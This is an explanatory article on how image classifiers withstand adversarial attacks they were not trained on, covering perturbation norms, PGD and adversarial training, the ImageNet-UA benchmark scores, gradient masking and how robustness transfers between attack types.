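# Robustness to adversarial attacks unseen in training, and defences that add signals to the input

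## What is an adversarial attack, and when does it count as unseen?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. The same change could also make a second network fail, even one trained on different images. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the standard illustration, in which a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern added still looks like a panda to people, but the network labels it a gibbon.

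The most dependable defence so far is to train the classifier on attacked images. But attackers can use attacks that the defender didn't train against, and how much of the protection carries over to those depends on what counts as a different attack. Researchers have used words like "unseen" and "unforeseen" for at least four different things. To tell them apart, we first need some definitions.

### Classifiers, losses and perturbation sets

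A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size in the widely used CIFAR-10 collection, has 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. A neural network classifier f turns this list into a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's parameters θ, which are numbers learned during training.

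Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y) to measure the error of a network with parameters θ on an image x with correct label y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. A training algorithm calculates how the loss changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to lower it. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed, calculate how the loss changes with each pixel value, and adjust the image to raise the loss. These rates of change for the pixel values make up the input gradient.

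*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) defines a perturbation set for each image, which contains every altered version that the attacker may submit. An adversarial example is a member of this set that the classifier gets wrong, although it got the original right. The definition relies on the researcher to choose the set, which should contain no image whose class looks different to a person. Whether a set meets that condition has to be tested empirically, and Kaufmann and colleagues ran a human study to check theirs.

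The alteration need not be invisible. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish changes people cannot detect from changes that only preserve the content. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match may crop the picture or refilm a television screen to evade automatic detection, and the viewers notice but do not care. The definition does not cover the opposite failure. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes images altered until the objects turn into colour noise, while the network keeps the original label with almost total confidence.

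### Norms and budgets

The commonest perturbation sets limit the size of the change. A norm is a rule for measuring that size, and three of them recur:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.

If an attacker changes the four values of an image by +3, −4, 0 and 0, the change has an L-infinity norm of 4, an L2 norm of 5 and an L1 norm of 7. The budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm the change may have.

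Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale this range to 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 252 can rise only to 255, because attacks clip their results to the valid range (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

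A small budget can do damage because many small changes add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by ε times n times the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an ε of 8/255 shifts the score by about 96 times the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 55 times smaller if the weights were all about equally large.

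The choice of norm matters because it determines which changes an attacker can make. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests defences for 32-by-32 images with an L2 budget of 1 and an L1 budget of 12. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move all 3,072 values by that amount, which gives an L2 norm of 1.74 and an L1 norm of 96, exceeding both budgets. But an L2 budget of 1 lets the attacker change one value from 0 to 255, about 32 times what the L-infinity budget permits. None of the three budgets allows every change that another allows. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) reports that on low-resolution images, a few random attempts at strongly altering one pixel were often enough to fool the classifier.

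### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. It computes the input gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. For an L-infinity budget, it runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
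2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has left the budget or the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained on CIFAR-10 using attacks with seven steps of 2 levels each and a budget of 8 levels. If a pixel's original value is 120 and the attack randomly starts it at 123, the value might move to 125, 127 and then 129, which the projection brings back to 128, the most the budget allows.

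Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the image and S is the set of allowed changes. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. For each batch of images, the training program freezes the network and runs PGD on each image. It then trains on the resulting images with their original labels, updating the parameters once. For the next batch, it computes new attacks against the updated network. Running seven attack steps before every update makes the procedure several times slower than normal training, and *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) still lists the extra computation as its drawback.

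On CIFAR-10, the defended network classified 87.3% of untouched images correctly, about eight points below the 95.2% that the same wide architecture could reach with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack.

The strength of the inner search matters a good deal in adversarial training. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) traces the method back to Szegedy and colleagues, who mixed adversarial and clean images, and to Goodfellow and colleagues, who made the adversarial images with the one-step attack. Networks trained on one-step attacks remained vulnerable to iterative ones. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, these networks overfitted to the narrow range of images that the one-step attack produces and had no robustness to PGD.

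In principle, the min-max aim offers a guarantee: if the loss is small for every change in S, no attack in S can succeed, however it is found. However, PGD only approximates the maximum, so a low loss under PGD is evidence for the guarantee but doesn't prove it. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside S.

### The families of attack

Plenty of alterations lie beyond that border and leave the class obvious to a person. They fall into rough families:

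- Norm-bounded attacks add small changes to the pixel values, within an L-infinity, L2 or L1 budget.
- Spatial attacks move pixels about. The elastic attack shifts each point of the image along a smooth field of little arrows, so that the picture warps.
- Colour attacks transform the colours of the whole picture, for instance by mapping each shade to a neighbouring one.
- Structured overlays lay a pattern over the picture and optimise its details. Kaufmann and colleagues built overlays of wood grain, coloured polygons and snow, and for the snow the attacker tunes the brightness of individual flakes.
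- Patch attacks replace one small region with anything at all and leave the rest alone.
- Generated images come from a generative model, a network that produces new pictures, and need not start from any particular photograph.

Attacks outside the norm-bounded family can also have a budget. In the attacks of Kaufmann and colleagues, a function builds the altered image from the original and a set of hidden variables, such as snowflake intensities. The budget limits these variables, and PGD searches over them instead of over pixels. Kaufmann and colleagues left out generated images partly because attacks that use them are hard to bound.

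### Four senses of "unseen"

An attack can be new to a defence only if the defence was fixed first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the order matters a great deal, because if the attacker has to commit to a fixed procedure first, the defender can collect samples of its output and train on them. Research on robustness usually makes the defender commit first. The four senses of "unseen" differ in what the attacker may then change.

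An attack is unseen in the mildest sense when it searches the same perturbation set with a new method. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), combines two improved versions of PGD, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) still describes it as a standardised test. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, to 44.04% at 8/255. Croce and Hein give the earlier figure as 47.04%, slightly above the 45.8% in the original paper, so the network kept most of its robustness by either figure. Another defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero under the same budget and norm, because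 the earlier search had missed adversarial examples that already existed.

An attack can also count as unseen because its budget is larger than the one used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Its accuracy under attack fell sharply once the budget went just above 0.3. Such tests are only useful for budgets up to 0.5, because an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than that can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier should be expected to read.

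Most people who ask about unseen attacks mean attacks from a different perturbation set than the one used in training. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, a common network design, trained against L-infinity attacks on ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy was 38.9% against L-infinity attacks at 4/255, but averaged 10.0% over the eight core attacks of their ImageNet-UA benchmark, which include warping, snow and wood grain. The term also covers milder cases, such as the L1 and L2 attacks that *AMRM-Pure* calls "unseen threats" for defences tuned on L-infinity. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) stress in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, an attack outside a defence's stated limits provides useful information about the system, but it does not refute the defence's claim.

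Finally, an adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. One of them, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the image then switch many units on or off, which makes the gradients useless to an attacker. This is called gradient masking. The defence looks strong because the search fails, but the adversarial examples still exist. When Croce and Hein attacked a network of this type, one of their gradient-based attacks left accuracy at its normal 79.28%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44%. This case suggests that the senses can overlap, since attacking a masked defence often requires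 a new search method.

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) uses a stricter definition, in which an adversary is unforeseen when the perturbation set at test time strictly contains the one used in training. The same kind of attack with a larger budget always qualifies. An L2 attack with a budget of 1 does not qualify against a defence trained on L-infinity attacks at 8/255, because neither set contains the other. The test would have to allow both kinds of change. The paper also fairly criticises earlier work for calling attacks unforeseen when they were no stronger than those used in training. For example, one defence was trained on a broad perceptual attack whose perturbation set already contained much of what its paper called unforeseen.

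Surviving AutoAttack shows little about robustness to warping or snow, because every search method within one set of perturbed images estimates the same quantity, the highest loss in that set. If training has lowered that maximum, then PGD, AutoAttack and any later search will all fail for the same reason, and each failed attack is further evidence that the maximum is low. But the min-max objective contains no term for images outside the set. For example, if a picture of a black line on white paper is shifted sideways by one pixel, nobody would notice, yet the values along the line's edges change by 255 levels, about 32 times what a budget of 8/255 permits. The trained network may behave well on such images, but that has to be tested by experiment.

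### Non-semantic features and signals added to the input

Several defences try to get this wider robustness by adding non-semantic features to the image. These are patterns that do not affect which class a person sees. In one example, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. The most harmful pattern had no recognisable connection with either digit, but adding it within a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. The term "non-robust feature" is narrower and means a pattern that predicts the label in ordinary data but stops doing so under a small allowed change.

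An input augmentation defence adds noise, patterns or computed signals to images. These defences differ in when the defender adds the signal and whether the signal carries information about the label.

| When the defender adds it | Without label information | With label information |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Random noise or random patterns | A different planted pattern for each class |
| At test time, before the attack | The same fixed pattern on every image | A signal computed to favour the known correct class |
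| At test time, after the attack | Fresh random noise | A counter-perturbation computed from the classifier's own guess |

Strictly speaking, adversarial training belongs in the upper right cell, because PGD uses the correct label to choose its changes. How the training changes are chosen affects robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on MNIST images with random noise and another on fast gradient sign attacks, with the same limit on the change to each pixel. Under attack, the adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of images, while the noise-trained network misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, and a network with no defence misclassified 89.4%.

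To add a signal before the attack, the defender must reach the image first, as the maker of a road sign or the publisher of a photograph could. The attacker then starts from the image with the signal already in it. Defending after the attack is harder. Purification, which processes an image before classification to remove a possible attack, also works at this stage. An attacker who knows the procedure can treat it as one more layer of the classifier and attack the two together. If the procedure is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as the standard remedy. The defender also does not know the correct label at this stage, so any label information in the added signal has to come from the attacked image, which the attacker chose to make the classifier guess wrong.

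## How is robustness measured across different kinds of attack?

To score a classifier against several attack families, researchers must decide how strong to make each attack and how to combine the results. The 2019 and 2023 versions of the ImageNet-UA benchmark differ on both choices. In both, the attacks are unseen in the sense that their perturbation sets differ from the one used in training.

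### The 2019 version: comparison with a specialist

Budgets from different families have different units. An elastic budget limits how far the attacker can move pixels, and an L-infinity budget limits how much the attacker can change their colour values, so a budget of 4 in one says nothing about a budget of 4 in the other. In the earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which appeared before Kaufmann became an author, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) put the attacks on a common scale by comparing each model with specialists, networks adversarially trained against the very attack in the test. Their score for a model under attack A is called Unforeseen Attack Robustness, or UAR:

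UAR(A) = 100 × [ Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆) ] / [ ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆) ]

Acc(A, ε) is the model's accuracy under attack A at budget ε. ATA (adversarial training accuracy) is the best accuracy any specialist reached at that budget. The ImageNet specialists all use the ResNet-50 architecture.

The formula divides by the specialists' accuracies because some attacks are harder to withstand than others, even for a defender who knows them in advance. Over the six budgets, the specialists' accuracies add up to 449.6 for an attack that adds simulated fog to the image, but only 356.2 for an attack on the compressed form of the image used in JPEG files. A model that averages 50% against both would have accuracies adding up to 300 for each attack, which gives a UAR of 67 against fog and 84 against JPEG. According to OpenAI's 2019 summary, a UAR near 100 means that the model does about as well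 as a defence built with knowledge of the attack. A score could exceed 100, since a larger network might beat the ResNet-50 specialists.

The choice of budgets can change the conclusion. One network trained on L2 attacks seemed to resist elastic warping at small budgets, but larger budgets showed that its robustness did not carry over. Kang and colleagues therefore chose the six budgets for each attack by a fixed procedure:

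1. Find the largest budget at which a specialist still scores within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary network reaches on clean images.
2. Keep doubling the budget until a specialist's accuracy falls below 25% or the images confuse people.
3. From these budgets, pick the six at which the specialists' accuracies best match those for the L-infinity attack.

For Gabor noise, a striped pattern laid over the picture, this gave ten candidates from 6.25 to 3,200. The six chosen were 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600.

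The overall score, mUAR, is the mean UAR over six attacks: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. Kang and colleagues advise against training on these six when reporting an mUAR, but encourage training on other attacks. Their test attacks try to make the model assign each image to a randomly chosen wrong class. Causing any error at all is easier, so the accuracies are probably somewhat higher than they would be against attacks that accept any wrong class.

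### The 2023 version: a plain average over eight attacks

The 2023 version drops the specialists. Its score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2, is the mean of the model's accuracies under eight core attacks, each at one budget:

UA2 = (1/8) × [ Acc(A₁, ε₁) + … + Acc(A₈, ε₈) ]

Kaufmann and colleagues chose the eight attacks for their diversity and effectiveness against both small and large models. Each attack has a low, a medium and a high budget, and "UA2" on its own refers to the medium budget. The table lists what the attacker can adjust, the three budgets, and the share of attacked images that people labelled correctly at the medium budget.

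| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | Low, medium, high budget | Correct labels from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Values in the compressed form of the image | 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 | 93.4% |
| Elastic | The field of arrows that warps the image | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | 92.0% |
| Wood | Inputs to the waves that draw the wood grain | 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 | 91.4% |
| Glitch | Shifts of the colour channels within horizontal bars | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 80.2% |
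| Kaleidoscope | Colours and edges of overlaid polygons | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 | 93.0% |
| Pixel | How coarse each block of the image looks | 3, 5, 10 | 92.6% |
| Snow | Brightness of individual flakes | 10, 15, 25 | 90.0% |
| Gabor | Values that generate a striped noise pattern | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 93.4% |

The budgets for the elastic, pixel and snow attacks are L2 limits on the adjustable values, and the others are L-infinity limits. PGD searches over these values for 80 to 100 steps. The starting points are random, but this barely affects UA2. Over five random seeds, its standard deviation was 0.1 points for one ResNet-50 network and 0.04 points for another.

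Under the benchmark's rules, the attacker has full access to the network, and the defender must let the attacker compute gradients. The defender may not use the eight test attacks to build the defence, but there are eleven further attacks supplied for tuning, including fog, motion blur and small whirlpools that twist parts of the image.

Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Only four attacks (elastic, JPEG, snow and Gabor) belong to both main sets, and the 2019 version used 100 ImageNet classes instead of the full 1,000. UAR also measures a model against what adversarial training could achieve, while a UA2 of 20 means that the model got 20% right on average and does not show how much better a model trained specifically against those attacks would have done.

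In the human study, four raters saw each image and either picked the correct class from a list or marked the image as too corrupted, and the majority answer counted. They labelled 95.4% of clean images correctly, and Kaufmann and colleagues report an average of 91.2% for attacked ones. Glitch was the outlier, with raters marking 16.0% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous. The results for the other seven attacks support the claim that attacked images keep their class.

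However, the raters had an easier task than the networks, because they chose from a subset of the classes and were told that one of the labels was right. The study also covers only the medium budget. In addition, the attacked image depends on the network. With the same large budget, an attack distorts the picture more when the defence is strong, as sample images in OpenAI's summary of the 2019 version show. If a much more robust model were developed, someone would have to check the images made to fool it.

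### Mean, worst attack, and surviving every attack

UA2 treats the eight attacks as equally likely. That suits a defender who expects a mixture of attacks, but an attacker who knows the model's weaknesses will choose the one that works best. Two scores for this case are the accuracy under the attack that lowers it most and the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in the suite. The second assumes that the attacker can choose the best attack for each image.

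Here are two invented models tested on three attacks, with all figures in per cent:

| Model | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Mean | Worst attack | Images surviving all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | between 0 and 35 |

Model A has the higher mean accuracy, and model B has the higher accuracy under the worst attack. B's last score, the share of images that survive every attack, depends on which images survive each one. If the same 35 images out of 100 survive each attack, the score is 35%. If images 1 to 35 survive the first attack, 36 to 70 the second and 66 to 100 the third, the score is 0%. This score can never exceed the accuracy under the worst attack, which can never exceed the mean.

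A mean score can depend heavily on one attack. Kaufmann and colleagues report a UA2 of 13.9 for a ResNet-50 trained on L2 attacks and 10.0 for one trained on L-infinity attacks. The L2 network's lead comes from the JPEG attack, under which it scores 39.7% and the L-infinity network 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the L-infinity network is slightly ahead, with a mean of 10.4 against 10.2. The kaleidoscope attack is the worst for both networks, reducing the L2 network's accuracy to 0.3% and the L-infinity network's to 0.7%. Judged by their worst attack, both networks fail, although their UA2 is six to nine times that of an undefended ResNet-50.

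Calculating the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all eight attacks requires results for each image, not just the accuracy for each attack. For the L2-trained network, this share is at most 0.3%. I think a benchmark of unseen attacks should publish it alongside the mean accuracy, since it comes closest to measuring what an informed attacker could do with the suite.

### Gradient masking and the signs of a failed search

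All these scores are reliable only if the attacks find the errors that exist. Gradient masking often makes attacks miss some, and a trivial change to the network can cause it.

Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 5 and the only other class a score of 2. The network exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities of about 95% and 5%. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, here 5%. If all the scores are multiplied by 100, the network still makes the same prediction on every image, so its adversarial examples are the same. But the probability of the wrong class is now about 10⁻¹³⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, so PGD stays at its starting point and the network appears robust to it.

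AutoAttack addresses this particular case by including two PGD variants with different losses. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that divides one gap between class scores by another, so multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several signs of gradient masking, each of which is a result that a working attack could not produce.

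Accuracy should keep falling as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, and more. Kaufmann and colleagues ran PGD at L-infinity budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 46.8% to 38.9% and then 23.9%. DINOv2, a large network pretrained on images without labels, fell only from 16.7% to 15.3% and then 14.4%. AutoAttack's cross-entropy variant of PGD cut DINOv2's accuracy to about 1% at every budget, and adding a variant that targets specific wrong classes cut it to 0.0%. These variants also follow gradients, so the gradients must have been usable and the plain PGD search was at fault.

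This matters for the whole benchmark because DINOv2 has the highest UA2 of the models tested. All eight core attacks use plain PGD, so its scores against snow or wood grain may be inflated too. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that future work compare against AutoAttack instead.

Another warning sign is that measured accuracy changes a lot when the attack takes more steps or uses a different loss. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a network trained on random noise, with extra weight on the noise that raised its loss the most. Its accuracy was 41.8% under ten steps of PGD, 33.5% under twenty, and 0.0% under an attack that compares the class scores directly. For a network trained on PGD attacks, the same three tests gave 50.9%, 49.5% and 49.2%.

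An attack that uses the network's own gradients should also do more damage than attacks that don't. The k-winners-take-all network failed this check, since random search did far more damage than gradient-based attacks. The core attacks of ImageNet-UA pass it on ordinary networks. With random settings, they left a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) with 69.2% accuracy on average. Accuracy was 57.3% when the attacks were computed on a different network and transferred, and 6.5% when they were computed on the transformer itself.

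### Why a fixed suite needs adaptive attacks beside it

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its component attacks fail on it. The attacks run one after another, so the amount of computation depends on how many images have withstood the earlier ones. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured this computation in queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the network. AutoAttack used about 195 queries on a network where no images were robust, and 7,566 on one where 77.1% were.

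A fixed suite like this makes results comparable and prevents defenders from choosing weak settings. But its designers had to make assumptions about how defences work, and a new defence may violate them. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An adaptive attacker can apply the rounding when computing the prediction and skip it when computing the gradient, which gives an approximate gradient that often points in a useful direction. JPEG compression also rounds values, so Kaufmann and colleagues had to make that step differentiable for the JPEG attack.

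ImageNet-UA requires defenders to supply usable gradients, so it excludes defences without them rather than testing them. To measure UA2 for a defence that purifies images before classifying them, each of the eight attacks must search for images that defeat the purifier and classifier together. An attack that targets the classifier alone is a weak test, even if it was unseen in training, as Snow can be.

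The strength of an adaptive attack depends on the effort and skill of whoever designs it, which is why Tramèr and colleagues could break defences whose inventors had already run adaptive evaluations. A fixed suite sets a minimum standard that everyone can check, while an adaptive attack is designed to target the weaknesses of one defence. If either succeeds, the claimed robust accuracy is too high.

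### Replacing the single budget with a curve

AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at one budget. Scionis and colleagues replace it with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change to each image that makes the network err. If the smallest changes found for four images have sizes 2, 5, 9 and 14, robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 4, 50% at 8 and 25% at 10. One set of searches gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget.

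To combine several attacks, Scionis and colleagues keep the smallest change that any of them found for each image, so an image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. Running every attack at full length would take many queries, so a selection program divides a limited number among them. It starts with no queries assigned and repeatedly gives more to whichever attack improves the combined result most per query. Scionis and colleagues used 17 defended networks to build ensembles with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, then tested them on 13 other networks. The ensembles cover changes measured by the L1, L2, L-infinity and L0 norms, the last of which counts how many values have changed.

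At the single budgets where researchers normally use AutoAttack, the largest ensemble lowered accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did on all 13 held-out networks for L2, on 10 for L1 and on 5 for L-infinity. On average, it left accuracy 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack did for L2, but 0.2 points higher for L-infinity. Over whole curves of accuracy against budget, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 13 networks for L1, 12 for L2 and 10 for L-infinity. This comparison is less fair to AutoAttack, because Scionis and colleagues had to run AutoAttack at ten budgets and join the points with straight lines, which make the attack look weaker than it is wherever the true curve falls below them.

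The curves also show that rankings depend on the budget. For L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places as the budget varied. All ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places under L-infinity attacks. To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues compare the area under each curve with that of an imaginary defence that matches, on each image, the best network in their pool for that image. This index averages over budgets, so, as they point out, it doesn't show whether a network is strong against small changes or large ones. The index also depends on which networks are in the pool.

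More queries can only reduce the size of the smallest successful change found, so a defence's measured curve can only move down. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an old defence's curve after all 12,000, testers can reject the new defence without running the remaining queries. If the new curve is above the old one, they have to continue the test.

The method has two gaps in measuring robustness to unseen attacks. The ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these do not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients. The ensembles also cover only norm-bounded changes. Scionis and colleagues say that patches and other alterations could be added, but the smallest successful warp and the smallest successful snowfall are measured in different units. Combining them would bring back the problem that UAR tried to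 solve with specialists.

### Random changes instead of the worst one

Adversarial tests look for a single harmful change. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the network still gives the correct label after a random change:

PR(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, for a random change δ of size at most γ

Zhang and colleagues used this measure to compare training methods across 229 networks and seven datasets. They report the average PR over the test images and the share of images whose PR exceeds a threshold such as 99%. Both figures include only images that the network classified correctly before the change.

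Robustness to random changes and robustness to attacks can differ greatly. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 kept its correct predictions under 97.6% of random changes of up to 0.03 per value, close to 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0%. The first figure helps estimate how often sensor noise will cause an error, but it is almost useless for predicting how the model will perform against an attacker.

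ImageNet-UA allows a similar comparison for larger distortions. Under its attacks with random settings, an ordinary ResNet-50 had 55.2% accuracy and one trained on L2 attacks had 43.2%. When the attacks were optimised, accuracy fell to 1.6% and 13.9%. The ordinary network seems more robust in the random test, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training improves robustness to random changes as well. Part of the disagreement comes from what each score measures. On clean images, the ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.1% accuracy and the L2-trained one has 56.1%. Under the random attacks, they keep roughly 73% and 77% of that accuracy, so the adversarially trained network loses proportionally less.

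### What no finite suite can show

Kang and colleagues say that ImageNet-UA does not guarantee robustness to every conceivable attack. Each accuracy in the suite is an upper estimate for one perturbation set, because a better search may find more errors, and it does not limit how badly the model might do on a different set. Researchers picked the eight attacks partly because they were easy to optimise, and a real attacker will use other criteria. Because the eight are not a random sample of the attacks a system will face, their results give no margin of error for a ninth.

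The attacks in a public suite also become less unforeseen over time. The rules forbid training on the eight attacks, but a research group can try fifty designs and publish the one with the highest UA2, so its choice of design depends on the results for snow and the other attacks. The eleven extra attacks help only if researchers tune on them instead.

Even a much larger suite would have to leave out some attacks. DINOv2 misclassifies 13.9% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs. If an attacker could swap a photograph for any other of the same class, accuracy would be zero for every class with at least one error, because the attacker could always submit a misclassified photograph. People would still recognise every picture. A claim of robustness therefore has to state which changes it covers. A high UA2 supports a claim of robustness to eight kinds of change, at medium budgets, against an attacker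 who uses PGD.

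## How far does training against one attack protect against others?

Adversarial training protects a classifier best against the attack it trained on, and its protection against other attacks varies a lot. In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, a network trained on L2 attacks was about four fifths as accurate against L-infinity attacks as a network trained on L-infinity attacks, while a network trained on warped images had almost no accuracy against them.

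### Training on each attack in turn

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained separate ResNet-50s against different attacks and tested each against all of them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, reprint the CIFAR-10 results for three attacks: L-infinity with a budget of 8/255, L2 with a budget of 1, and StAdv, a spatial attack that warps the image by moving its pixels short distances. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

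| Training | Clean images | L-infinity attack | L2 attack | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Spatial | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| All the attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 |

The three specialists score between 47.8% and 53.9% on their own attacks, so the attacks are about equally hard for a model trained against them. The low scores elsewhere in the table therefore come from the mismatch between training and test attacks, not from one attack being stronger than the rest.

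Transfer also depends on the direction. Training on L2 attacks gives 39.5% accuracy against L-infinity attacks, but training on L-infinity attacks gives only 19.2% against L2 attacks. Very little robustness transfers between the spatial attack and the other two in either direction. The spatial specialist does no better against small pixel changes than a network with no defence, although its clean accuracy is close to that of the other specialists.

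An attacker who can choose among the three attacks would reduce the accuracy of every network trained against only one of them to 7.8% or less. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, Laidlaw and colleagues measured the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under each of five attacks: L-infinity, L2, JPEG, spatial and recolouring. This share was 0.5% for a network trained on L-infinity attacks and 12.3% for one trained on L2 attacks.

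### Larger training budgets and the choice of norm

The 2019 ImageNet-UA study tested on ImageNet-100 whether a larger training budget also helps against other attacks. Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks against eight attacks at a range of maximum budgets, drawing a random budget up to the maximum for each training step. The training attacks took 10 steps, or 30 for elastic warping, and the test attacks took 200.

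The table shows some of the networks trained on L-infinity and L2 attacks. Budgets are in colour levels from 0 to 255, so an L2 budget of 2,400 is about 9.4 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Apart from clean accuracy, the scores are UAR, which is accuracy as a percentage of what specialists achieve. The last column is the mean over six attacks that none of these networks trained on.

| Training attack and budget | Clean accuracy | UAR, L-infinity | UAR, L2 | Mean UAR, six unseen attacks |
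|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

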